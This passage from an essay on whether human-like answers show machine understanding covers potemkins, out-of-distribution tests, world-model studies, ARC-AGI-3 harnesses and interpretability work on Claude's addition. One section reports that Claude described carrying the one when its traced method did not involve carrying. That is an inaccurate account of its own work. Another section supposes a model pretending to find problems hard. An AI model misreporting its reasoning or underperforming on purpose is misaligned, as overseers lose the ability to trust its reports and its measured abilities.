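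The other test began with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and then grade the answers. For example, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people at a family reunion. The first person's father's grandfather was the brother of the second person's mother's grandfather. Claude gave the right answer, third cousins, but did not mark it correct when grading.

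Mancoridis and colleagues regard 0.62 as a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They reason that a model that marks its own answer wrong misunderstood either when it answered or when it marked, and that it may also have missed other wrong answers. But a badly worded question can produce the same disagreement without any misunderstanding of the concept, and so can a slip, such as a tired teacher marking a correct sum wrong. The figure is therefore a lower bound only if such cases are rare.

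### Would people pass the same tasks?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes the study for having no human baseline. Students often memorize a definition for an exam without being able to apply it, so a correct definition might not show understanding in people either. Its author also objects that doubling the rates makes them look worse, and finds it strange that the examples of psychological bias came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The author still takes the results as some evidence that models generalize badly, and guesses that people would fail less often.

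The doubling is a matter of presentation, which the paper explains. The missing baseline is a more serious problem, because the paper's central claim is that the models' mistakes are unlike people's. Mancoridis and colleagues consider whether people would also fail the tasks, but they say only that "qualitatively" this is not the case and give examples of failures that people who understood the concept would not make.

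Some of those examples are convincing on their own. It is hard to imagine a person who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme and hear that two words don't rhyme, but offers them as a rhyme anyway. But many people could define a Pareto optimal outcome as one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse, and then fail to find one in a table of payoffs. An overall failure rate of 40% doesn't show how many of the failures are ones that people might also make. The labels may be doubtful too, particularly for psychological biases, because Ying and colleagues' participants often disagreed with official answers on subjective topics.

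Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed the concern about memorized definitions by simulating stricter exams, which required several correct classifications as well as a definition. Models that passed did only modestly better on further questions, which suggests that easily memorized definitions were only part of the problem. To measure how far the models differed from people, researchers would need to give a group of people the same tasks.

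Potemkins are not a counterexample to the linking premise, even if every failure was unlike a human one. The models' answers differed from people's once somebody asked the right questions, so premise 3 of the numbered argument fails. The study shows how easily a tester could believe premise 3 after an ordinary exam. The models it tested are now old, and newer ones may fail this way much less often. The reasoning about exams would still apply to newer models until somebody had checked what their remaining mistakes were like.

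### Mistakes that models share with people

Models also make some of the mistakes people make. People often accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is true. An example is "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", which is invalid because grass also needs water but isn't a flower. When an argument's subject affects how people judge its logic, psychologists call it a content effect.

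Another example is the Wason selection task. People see four cards and a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and have to choose which cards to turn over to check it. They find this hard with letters and numbers, but easier when the rule is about the legal drinking age and the cards show drinks and ages.

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Lampinen and colleagues that found content effects in language models. The models were more accurate when the logical conclusion was also believable. When logic and believability conflicted, they erred in the same direction as people. They were also less confident about the problems that took people longer to solve.

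These findings weaken the argument that a model can't be reasoning because it makes such errors, since people make them too and nobody concludes that people can't reason. It is less clear whether the models do reason. They may be weighing meaning against logical form, as people seem to, or they may have picked up the bias from text written by people who had it. Either way, a standard that strictly required matching human performance would count the errors in a model's favour, and training a model to avoid them would make it less humanlike even though its logic improved.

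Models do not always behave like people when they are supposed to. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tested models as stand-ins for the participants in well-known psychology experiments. In one, the Trust Game, a player decides how much money to give a second player, who then decides how much to give back. Two models usually recognized this experiment but failed to reproduce people's behaviour. In a different experiment, one model reproduced people's behaviour without recognizing the study.

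The Trust Game has no correct amount to hand over, so the models were not making a mistake when they departed from human behavior. A tester therefore can't score their choices for correctness. The same is true of much ordinary conversation, including most questions about which of two jokes is funnier. Human responses are the only standard available for these questions, so a tester who stops using them to score arithmetic still needs them here.

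### Which mistakes to excuse

If a tired bookkeeper gets three totals wrong, nobody doubts that she can add, but testers are often less forgiving with machines. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls this habit "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for measuring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do. For example, a linguist might require near-perfect grammar from a model before crediting it with humanlike competence, while ignoring the slips that people make. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet, but also against reading human qualities into their output too readily.

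A model sometimes gets a problem wrong even though it can solve it. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss an experimental model that can spend more or fewer rounds of calculation on a question before it answers. In one test, someone tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model had to fill in what was too big. With few rounds it favoured "jars", which makes no sense, but with more it favoured "glow sticks". Its weights were the same both times, so the first answer was poor evidence that it couldn't solve the problem.

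In the experiment behind Hu and Frank's finding about extra task demands, asking a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" was better English often gave worse results than checking which sentence the model assigned a higher probability.

An excuse of this kind needs evidence. The bookkeeper gets her totals right after a night's sleep, and the equivalent evidence for a model would be that it gets the answer right with more calculation or a simpler format. GPT-4o's failed rhyme could be excused as a slip in writing the lines, since the model recognized that the words didn't rhyme and so arguably knew what a rhyme was. Mancoridis and colleagues, however, take such inconsistency as a sign that the model had no single coherent idea of the concept.

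Their own figures are inconclusive on whether the models' failures were slips. If they were, models that work through intermediate steps should do better on both self-checking tests. These models contradicted themselves less about their own examples than ordinary models from the same developers did, but they disagreed with themselves more often when grading their own answers. The LessWrong critic couldn't explain the second result.

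### Better than nearly everybody

Turing's machine had to hide its skill at arithmetic, and some models now have much more mathematical skill to hide. In September 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the figure as 98%. Later that month, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, henry (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI that Astra had solved the last remaining problem.

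Most people would presumably solve none of these problems. If a machine's answers have to match theirs, Astra fails that standard on nearly every question, and any interrogator could immediately identify it as the machine by asking a Tier 4 problem. Error consistency can't show which machines are more humanlike here either, because kappa is 0 between any machine and a person who gets everything wrong.

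The numbered argument doesn't show that Astra understands no mathematics, because premise 3 is false of Astra and so the argument doesn't apply to it. Turing pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Nobody would infer that the man couldn't think. It would be just as bad to infer that Astra doesn't understand mathematics because its mathematics is too good to pass for a human's. Still, a standard for understanding that doesn't cover mathematics at this level leaves out one of the cases people most want to settle.

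A supporter might suggest that Astra should play Turing's game properly and pretend to find the problems hard. If no judge could detect the pretence, Astra would pass, while an honest copy of the same program would fail. The two would differ only in whether they imitated a person struggling with mathematics, which has nothing to do with how well either understands it.

ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without stated rules, allows a more direct comparison because its designers measured people's moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the people who solved them. Astra scored 99.9% with software OpenAI had tailored to it, but 62.7% with the neutral software the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare models.

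Whether Astra matched people's success depended on the test conditions. With the tailored software, it differed from people mainly by playing better, and a rule that counts this as a failure to match them seems perverse.

### People as a minimum

The natural reply is that human performance is a minimum for machines to reach, not a pattern to copy. On this view, a machine passes if it does at least as well as people, whether or not it makes the same mistakes. It can answer "five cents" or solve research problems and still pass.

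Millière and Rathkopf defend a similar view. They accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, since those are the ones they know, but treat them as a guide to what to look for, not as a list of requirements. They argue that a model that had learned a general method for addition would be able to add, even if its method differed from the human one, because the method would work on new sums. A model that had only memorized an enormous table of sums would not be able to add, because it could not handle sums outside the table.

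This standard is better than strict matching, and it avoids the absurd verdicts about Astra. But the argument from indistinguishable answers no longer supports it, because that argument relied on the machine's answers being no different from people's. When a sceptic points to a difference, a supporter now has to explain why it doesn't matter.

The linking premise must also change, to the claim that where a machine's answers are at least as good as people's, its understanding is at least as great. This is usually true of people, since someone who solves harder problems than her classmates generally understands more mathematics than they do. The premise needs a separate defence for machines, since even a pocket calculator meets the human minimum for multiplication.

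A supporter will answer that the machine has to meet the minimum across all tasks, and the calculator can't hold a conversation. That is fair, but the outcome depends on how the tester combines the results. If an average is enough, a model can make up for its potemkins with excellent definitions. If the machine has to do at least as well as people on every question, it can fail for one mistake that people wouldn't make, so the test again depends on human error patterns. The tester could allow mistakes that someone who understood might make, but would then need a way to identify them.

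If machines are allowed to make different kinds of mistakes from people, there is also no longer the same reason to trust exams written for people, which are short because examiners know how people go wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions can still be expected to get about 95% on another sample of the same kind. This inference doesn't depend on how people make mistakes, but it covers only questions of that kind. Anyone who uses human performance as a minimum standard and wants to know about anything else has to test it directly.

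## Unfamiliar questions: where agreement with humans can break down

Suppose a tester asks a machine and a group of people the same 300 questions, and their answers match every time under a rule she chose beforehand. For Premise 3 of the numbered argument to be true, the machine's answers must also match people's on every question she didn't ask. She can use statistics to work out how much the 300 matches establish.

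### What 300 matching answers establish

If the machine disagrees with people on a fraction p of all questions, and the tester draws n of them at random, her chance of seeing no disagreement is

(1 − p)^n

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A machine that disagreed with people on 1% of questions or more would pass her test less than one time in twenty, so she can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3/n after n matches and no mismatches. It falls to 0.1% with 3,000 questions, but no finite number of questions brings it to zero.

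A supporter of the human standard could accept a machine that disagrees with people on one question in a thousand. People disagree with one another far more often than that, so such rare disagreement would hardly distinguish the machine from a person.

A bigger problem is that the limit applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the 300. (Shieber's calculation with the dartboard depends on the same condition.) Suppose the tester took all her questions from everyday conversation, but 5% of the questions users really ask are of a kind she never thought of. If the machine fails 60% of those and 1% of the rest, its overall failure rate is

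0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 3.95%

This is about four times the limit she reported. Testing more everyday questions would not have helped. If she had drawn 300 questions from the full mix instead, her chance of seeing no failures would have been about 1 in 200,000.

The overall rate also depends on who is asking. If half of someone's questions were of the untested kind, the machine would fail on about 30% of that person's questions.

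A question is out-of-distribution if the system was not trained or tested on questions of that kind. A tester can check her own test questions, but she rarely knows everything in a model's training text, so she often can't tell whether a question is new to the model or only to her test.

### Winograd schemas and shortcuts

A machine can match people on one kind of question and fail on another because it relies on a shortcut, a feature of the test questions that gives the right answer without the ability being tested. Hector Levesque proposed Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences like the one about the councilmen and the demonstrators, as an alternative to Turing's game. The designers tried to avoid pairs that simple word associations could settle, but the schemas still allowed shortcuts to some extent.

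In the invented sentence "The lorry couldn't get under the bridge because it was too low", a reader who pictures the scene knows that "it" means the bridge. A program that had only counted which words occur together could also choose the bridge, because people write about low bridges more often than low lorries. If "tall" replaces "low", the same counting favours the lorry. The program would get both versions right without representing anything about lorries fitting under bridges.

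By about 2020, language models scored close to people on the standard collection of these schemas. But models could solve some of the sentences using associations of this kind, and many of the sentences had been on the web for years, so they could have been in the training data. The scores therefore overstated how much the models knew about councilmen and lorries, though it is hard to say by how much.

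Armstrong's 2013 argument about the school inspector applies to Winograd schemas. A high score would have been impressive from a program that nobody had designed with the schemas in mind. Once developers began using them to compare their models, a high score was weaker evidence of anything beyond skill at the schemas themselves, even if nobody cheated.

In 2021 Armstrong suggested a way to find better test questions. Imagine a model that has read someone's diary, which mentions the weather each day, and has to write the next entry. It might take a shortcut and simply continue the text, or it might work out tomorrow's weather and what the diarist would write about it. The two methods would usually give similar entries. But suppose the last entry says that if tomorrow is sunny, the diarist will go away for two days and leave the diary behind. A model that works out what this implies should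 predict a blank page after a sunny forecast, while one that only continues the text has no basis for that prediction. To find out which method a model uses, a tester needs questions like this one, where the two methods lead to different answers.

Armstrong also tried such a question on GPT-3. He gave it a numbered list of instructions for anyone continuing the text, such as to identify themselves, not use a list, write numbers in words, and stop after ten sentences. The text broke off in the middle of the eleventh item, with "The problems began when I started to". GPT-3 continued with a string of facts about a children's novel, including several dates in figures, and broke nearly every rule. Armstrong concluded that it had shown no sign of understanding the instructions, which he thought most people would easily understand.

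A commenter disagreed. The instructions contradicted each other and stopped halfway through, so the commenter couldn't tell what a correct continuation would be. The commenter also remembered an exercise from school and the Boy Scouts. Pupils get a sheet with instructions to read everything before they begin, and the last item is to write their name and do nothing else. The commenter said most people fail it, and suggested asking more humans before making claims about what humans do.

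Neither of them had measured how people do on such tasks. GPT-3 was also an odd choice for a test of obedience, since OpenAI had trained it to continue text but had not yet trained it to follow instructions, as chatbots are. The commenter's advice was still good, and some later researchers have followed it.

### Rewording moral scenarios

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, gave people and models the same questions in familiar and altered forms. They started from a 2023 study by Dillion and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Some researchers took results like this as a sign that models could stand in for human participants.

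Schröder and colleagues chose 30 of the scenarios and rewrote each one so that most of the words stayed the same but the meaning changed. In one case they changed a single letter, so that "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame him" ended with "to shave him" instead.

The researchers recruited people in the United States through Prolific and kept the answers of 374. Each person rated either the original scenarios or the reworded ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models got the same instructions, including a warning that some of the behaviour might seem bizarre and that this was not an error. The models also got some examples of rated scenarios. One of them, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers trained further on about 10 million answers from 160 psychology experiments to predict human behaviour.

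| Rater | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Testing only the original scenarios would have shown almost perfect agreement, but the reworded ones revealed large differences. People gave an average of 2.60 to someone who campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and −1.35 to someone who campaigns to release *rightfully* convicted ones, while GPT-4o-mini gave 3.86 and 3.81.

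The fall in correlation probably overstates the difference somewhat, because correlations tend to be lower when ratings cover a narrower range. People's average ratings ran from about −3.5 to 3.4 for the original scenarios, but only from about −1.9 to 3.0 for the reworded ones. The last column of the table doesn't have this problem, and it also shows the difference. Chance variation among the participants can't explain much of the difference, because with nearly 190 people rating each version, a typical average is accurate to within about 0.3.

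People did not always notice the changes. "Person X helped a man in a wheelchair cross a busy intersection" became "helped a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection", which sounds like an attempt to kill him. The average human rating fell only from 3.32 to 1.76, still well on the ethical side. Some participants presumably read the sentence they expected rather than the one on the page. GPT-4o-mini rated the changed sentence 3.60, which suggests that it missed the change more completely than people did.

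People sometimes make this mistake too, but across the 30 scenarios they changed their ratings by much more than any of the models did. This is better evidence than Armstrong's trick with GPT-3, because people answered the altered questions under nearly the same conditions. But it covers only moral ratings, and the models are old. Agreement is more robust on some other subjects. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) cites studies in which models reproduced cultural differences in personality and predicted people's judgements about what they sense.

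A similar problem has turned up with reasoning about other people's beliefs. In a typical test story, someone finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the question is what she thinks is inside. According to Schröder and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kosinski found that models answered such tests much as nine-year-old children do. But they report that when Hu and colleagues (2025) altered the stories slightly, for instance by making the container transparent, models ignored the change and gave absurd answers. Someone who can see the popcorn won't expect chocolate, whatever the label says. Researchers would need to test nine-year-olds on the altered stories too before extending the comparison to them, since a child might also miss the word "transparent".

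### Routes through Manhattan

Researchers can study this more precisely in a small artificial setting where they know every correct answer. One example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into any column with space until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without looking at the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A tester who checked only whether its next move was legal would think it knew the game almost perfectly.

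In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a model that predicts well has learned how its world works. They turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of compass directions and trained small models, of the same general type as GPT-2, to predict the next direction. Each list began with the start and destination, and the training data included no map.

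The model trained on shortest routes made legal turns nearly every time on new journeys, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible. Anyone who judged it by its directions would probably have said that it knew the city.

Vafa and colleagues then tested the model in a different way, giving it pairs of routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. A driver should have the same choices after either route, so they checked whether the model accepted the same continuations after both. It scored only 0.10 on this measure, where 1 is perfect.

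The researchers also tested detours. At each turn, there was a small chance that they would replace the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest, and the model had to continue from there. Without detours, 99% of its journeys were valid. This fell to 66% when the chance of a detour was 1% per turn, and to 6% when the chance was 10%. The detours were always legal and left a route to the destination, so someone with a mental map could have coped.

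Another model, trained on random journeys, was much more robust. Even when the chance of a detour was 75% at every turn, about half of its journeys were valid. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by 6,400 of its journeys, it contained streets with impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether a few errors by the model could have caused this, they added random errors to correct journeys at the same rate, and got a map much closer to the real one. They concluded that this model had not recovered the street map either.

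In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the random-wandering model and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the model's internal state that the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the recorded position to a different intersection, the model usually chose the right turn for the new position, so it was using this information to steer.

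According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position on it. This happened mostly on long journeys when the destination was still far away, a situation that was very rare in training. In these cases, the signal for the current corner weakened, signals for other corners interfered with it, and the model suggested turns that would have been legal elsewhere. When they kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of journeys without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

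By the same test, the shortest-routes model identified only 12.7% of intersections reliably. In terms of competence and performance, the two models failed on unfamiliar journeys for different reasons, since the first had mostly learned the map but had trouble using it, while the shortest-routes model seems never to have learned much of it. Their answers were not enough to establish which model had which problem, although the shortest-routes model's much worse results with detours were a strong hint.

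Neither study reports how well a person would do. A Manhattan taxi driver on a detour can look out of the window, but the models had only a list of turns. The fair comparison is with a driver who sits in a closed room, hears sixty directions read out, and has to say which turns are possible next. She might well lose her place too, but that wouldn't show that she didn't know Manhattan.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. With partial clues, it often treated two sets of statements differently even though they allowed the same arrangements, and it scored 0.21 on the measure used for the taxi models. Again, people might find partial clues harder, since they would have to keep track of several possible arrangements at once.

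### Planets without gravity

A model can also fail when a question uses familiar facts for an unfamiliar purpose. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the history of science. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could use the shapes of planets' orbits to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity, which people could also use to work out other things, including the forces on the planets.

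Researchers trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then gave it a new task, predicting the force on each planet. They trained it a little further on a small number of correct forces and tested it on the rest. A model that had learned Newton's law from the orbits should have needed very few examples, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them.

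The model predicted forces poorly. To see what law, if any, its predictions followed, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. For one sample of solar systems, the formula that best fit the model's predictions was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the masses. The formula was different for each of four other samples. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time when the researchers applied it to a simple program with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities.

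Kepler would also have failed this test, since he didn't have Newton's law, and it would be harsh to say he understood nothing about planets. But a person who had grasped some regularity about forces, even a wrong one, would probably apply it to every solar system. The model's answers implied a different law for each sample, which looks more like separate rules of thumb than one mistaken theory.

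Results from the board game Othello suggest what such rules of thumb might be. Vafa and colleagues took models that made legal moves nearly all the time and trained them further to report the positions of the pieces. The reported board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. That is good enough for a model that only has to choose a legal move. A test of legal moves would never reveal these errors, but asking which player has more pieces might.

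These were small models trained only on orbits or games. In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues tried a similar task on three general-purpose language models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data certainly included text about Newton. They gave each model 450 points on a planet's orbit around its sun, with the size of the force at 10 of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. They didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor.

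These models would surely have stated the law of gravity correctly if asked. Their failure resembles potemkin understanding, in which a model defines a concept correctly but can't use it. The experiment was small, though, with five solar systems and no human participants. Plenty of people who passed physics at school would also not think to apply Newton's law to a column of unlabelled numbers.

### Games without instructions

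All of these results concern models from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models have since improved very quickly at some tasks designed to be unfamiliar. The clearest case is ARC-AGI-3. By the ARC Prize Foundation's figures, the best score among leading models was 0.50% when it released the games in March 2026. By September, as already mentioned, Astra had reached 62.7% with neutral software and 99.9% with software tailored to it. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, these are the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. (A harness connects a model to the games, shows it the screen and carries out its moves.)

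The harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains between steps. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

OpenAI had already complained about this in July, when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, got puzzlingly low scores. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored three times as high when it could retain its reasoning and condense its record of the game as it played. With both settings on, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

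Memory seems to matter more here than how long a model thinks. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with about $26,000.

The right score to use depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them all alike. TNW admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9%, from the adapter, beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. There is a good case for using the adapter to compare Astra with people. A person halfway through a game remembers what she was thinking a minute ago and doesn't have to continue from her notes alone. The 62.7% therefore probably understates what Astra can do under similar conditions.

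The opposite worry is that the adapter solves part of the problem for the model. The Live Science article reports criticism that Astra's best score depended on specialized software that rival developers couldn't use. But keeping a record of one's own reasoning is much closer to having an ordinary memory than to using a calculator in an arithmetic exam, which would be fair to object to. Even without such a record, Astra solved far more than any model could in March.

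It is harder to say how unfamiliar the games still were. ARC Prize tested Astra on games that it does not publish, so the model can't have memorized their solutions from the web. But other games in the series are public, and a developer with six months to prepare could train a model on those and on many imitations. A kind of game that was out-of-distribution in March might not be by September. Armstrong's point about tests may therefore apply to Astra, and we can't tell from a high score whether it does.

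The achievement is real whether or not Astra had practised on similar games, because it would still have to work out the rules of each new one, as a person who has played many computer games does. In a statement OpenAI published at the launch, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His claim covers only the benchmark, and ARC Prize also warned, according to Live Science, that these closed puzzles leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world. In these games, unlike in a job interview, the same move in the same situation always has the same result.

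Results like Astra's make it unwise to treat an old failure as a permanent limit. Someone who concluded in March that models couldn't learn unfamiliar games would have been wrong within six months. But these results don't show that the next unfamiliar kind of question will go as well, because the arithmetic about untested questions applies to Astra too.

### When people fail as well

A supporter of the human standard could reply to all the failures in this section that people also do badly outside their experience. A good cook may be unable to read a menu in a foreign alphabet, and the commenter's schoolmates failed to follow a sheet of instructions. If people fail on unfamiliar questions as often as the machine does, those questions don't reveal a difference between them.

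The reply is sound but incomplete. People and the machine may fail at the same rate but on different questions, so equal failure rates don't show that their answers match.

A fair comparison must first measure how far performance drops from familiar questions to altered ones, for both people and machines. Suppose people get 90% of the familiar questions right and 70% of the altered ones, while a machine gets 95% and then 40%. People fail too, but their score falls by 20 points and the machine's by 55. If the two drops were about the same, the supporter would have a good reply. Schröder and colleagues' experiment allows this kind of comparison, although moral ratings don't have correct answers to count.

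The altered questions should also be about equally new to people and models, which is difficult to arrange. A legal puzzle that none of the human participants have seen may resemble dozens in a model's training text. A person who has never played a particular ARC-AGI-3 game has still spent years moving objects and noticing what happens, so the game is less unfamiliar to her than it seems. Researchers could invent a small system that neither side has seen, such as a card game with arbitrary rules, teach it to both, and then change the rules a little at a time. They could then compare how quickly each side's performance falls as the game becomes less like the one they learned. Researchers might still disagree about whether cards are as familiar to a model as to a person.

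The test conditions should match too, down to whether each side knows to expect trick questions, as both did in the rewording study.

One way to tell whether a failure is a slip or a real gap in understanding is to correct it and see what happens next. If someone pointed out the word "into" to the participants who approved of helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection, most of them would presumably be horrified and read the remaining scenarios more carefully. A tester could do the same with a model. If its ratings then also reflected similar changes in scenarios it hadn't yet seen, its failure would look much like theirs. If it corrected only that one answer and still gave a favorable rating to the campaign to free the rightfully convicted, it would be much harder to excuse the failure on the grounds that people misread things too.

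## The same answers from different internal processes

Two systems can work differently inside and still give the same answer to every question. Addition is a simple example. To add 36 and 59, most people who learned arithmetic at school add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which gives 95. The procedure works for whole numbers of any length.

You can also add 36 and 59 with pebbles, by making a pile of each size and moving pebbles one at a time from the second pile to the first until the second is empty. Moving a pebble doesn't change the total, so the first pile must end up with the sum.

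Carrying and moving pebbles compute the same function, meaning they give the same result for every pair of numbers. Correct answers therefore can't show which procedure a machine uses, but the time it takes might. Adding two six-digit numbers takes about six steps by carrying but could take hundreds of thousands with pebbles. The errors a machine makes when damaged might also show which procedure it uses. A machine that carries but has stored 6 + 9 wrongly will get only some sums wrong, while a machine that drops a pebble can be out by one on any sum.

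### When the difference matters

A child who uses pebbles can still add, so the difference in method doesn't seem to matter for addition itself. It can matter in other problems. Suppose another child carries by rote and doesn't know that the 1 she carries stands for ten. Asked to add 1 hour 56 minutes and 2 hours 59 minutes, she may treat them as 156 and 259, get 415, and write "4 hours 15 minutes". A child who knows why carrying works will see that sixty minutes make an hour, and get 4 hours 55 minutes.

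So a process matters to understanding when it determines what else the system can do. A supporter of the human standard can accept this, because premise 3 of the numbered argument covers questions about hours as well as plain sums. But no tester can ask every question, and knowing the process helps the tester predict the answers to those left unasked. For example, anyone who knew that the child carried by rote could have predicted her mistake.

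Block used his lookup-table machine to argue for the stronger claim that the process matters even when it doesn't affect any answer. Someone who rejects that claim still has a good reason to look inside a machine.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Their employer, Anthropic, had released the model in October 2024. The researchers found that Claude reached the right answer through two parallel paths, without carrying or counting.

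- One path estimated the size of the answer. Parts of the network that respond to adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a part that stands for a sum near 92.
- The other path worked out only the last digit. Parts that respond to numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated a part that stands for a sum ending in 5.

Together these determine the answer, because 95 is the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. The next closest such number, 85, is seven away.

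To find the last digit, Claude relies on a memorized table of one-digit sums, as most people do. But it doesn't need to carry as they do, because the estimate accounts for the tens. The estimate can be poor, but it has to be less than five away from the true sum, or a wrong number with the right last digit may be just as close to the estimate.

The researchers then asked Claude how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced how Claude had produced the 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same paths as before and no carrying. They think Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its way of adding emerged as training adjusted its weights.

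A false account of a skill doesn't show that the skill is missing. A cyclist usually begins a left turn by steering briefly to the right, but many good cyclists would deny it. Still, the result is awkward for the human standard. Most people would explain 95 as Claude did, and their explanation would usually be true, but it doesn't describe how Claude added. A tester can't find out how a machine works just by asking it, even if its answer is the one a person would give.

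### How the researchers traced the paths

Single units in a network are hard to interpret because each is involved in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model that approximately reproduces the network's activity using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and each often stands for something recognizable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. To see what the addition features did, the researchers gave Claude all 10,000 addition problems using two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which problems activated each feature.

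For a given question, the researchers traced which features activated which others, removed the features that made little difference, and grouped the rest by hand. The resulting diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test such hypotheses, they altered features in Claude itself. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

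The researchers did something similar with addition. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in texts with no plus sign, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. *Polymer* began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, or 1995 for volume 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, Claude predicted 1998. The 6-and-9 feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where one period began at minute 6 and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes.

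This is fairly good evidence that Claude had learned more than a list of sums. It used the same internal step wherever the text required addition, although the researchers don't know how it recognized that a journal reference did.

The method has serious limits. It gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and they published the successes. Even the successful cases capture only a small part of what happens inside Claude. The replacement model makes errors that nobody can interpret, and it doesn't show how the network selects which earlier words to draw on. When the researchers altered features, some of the effects followed automatically from how they made the change, so they put most weight on changes in Claude's final answers.

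The sums were also short. Carrying works the same way for longer numbers, but an estimate within five of a nine-digit total has to be almost exact. A model with the two paths described here would probably fail on long sums unless it had another method for them or wrote out its working.

On some other questions, Claude's steps looked more like a person's. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested disturbed vision, a sign of pre-eclampsia. Features for pre-eclampsia were active, though the researchers hadn't mentioned it. When they suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

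In another case, a man had swollen ankles and was getting short of breath, and Claude sensibly suggested asking about chest pain. But the features for the heart condition behind that question received only weak input from his symptoms, and the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude was comparing diagnoses. An examiner would probably give both answers full marks, although the tracing gives more reason to trust the process that produced the first.

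### Predicting people without working as they do

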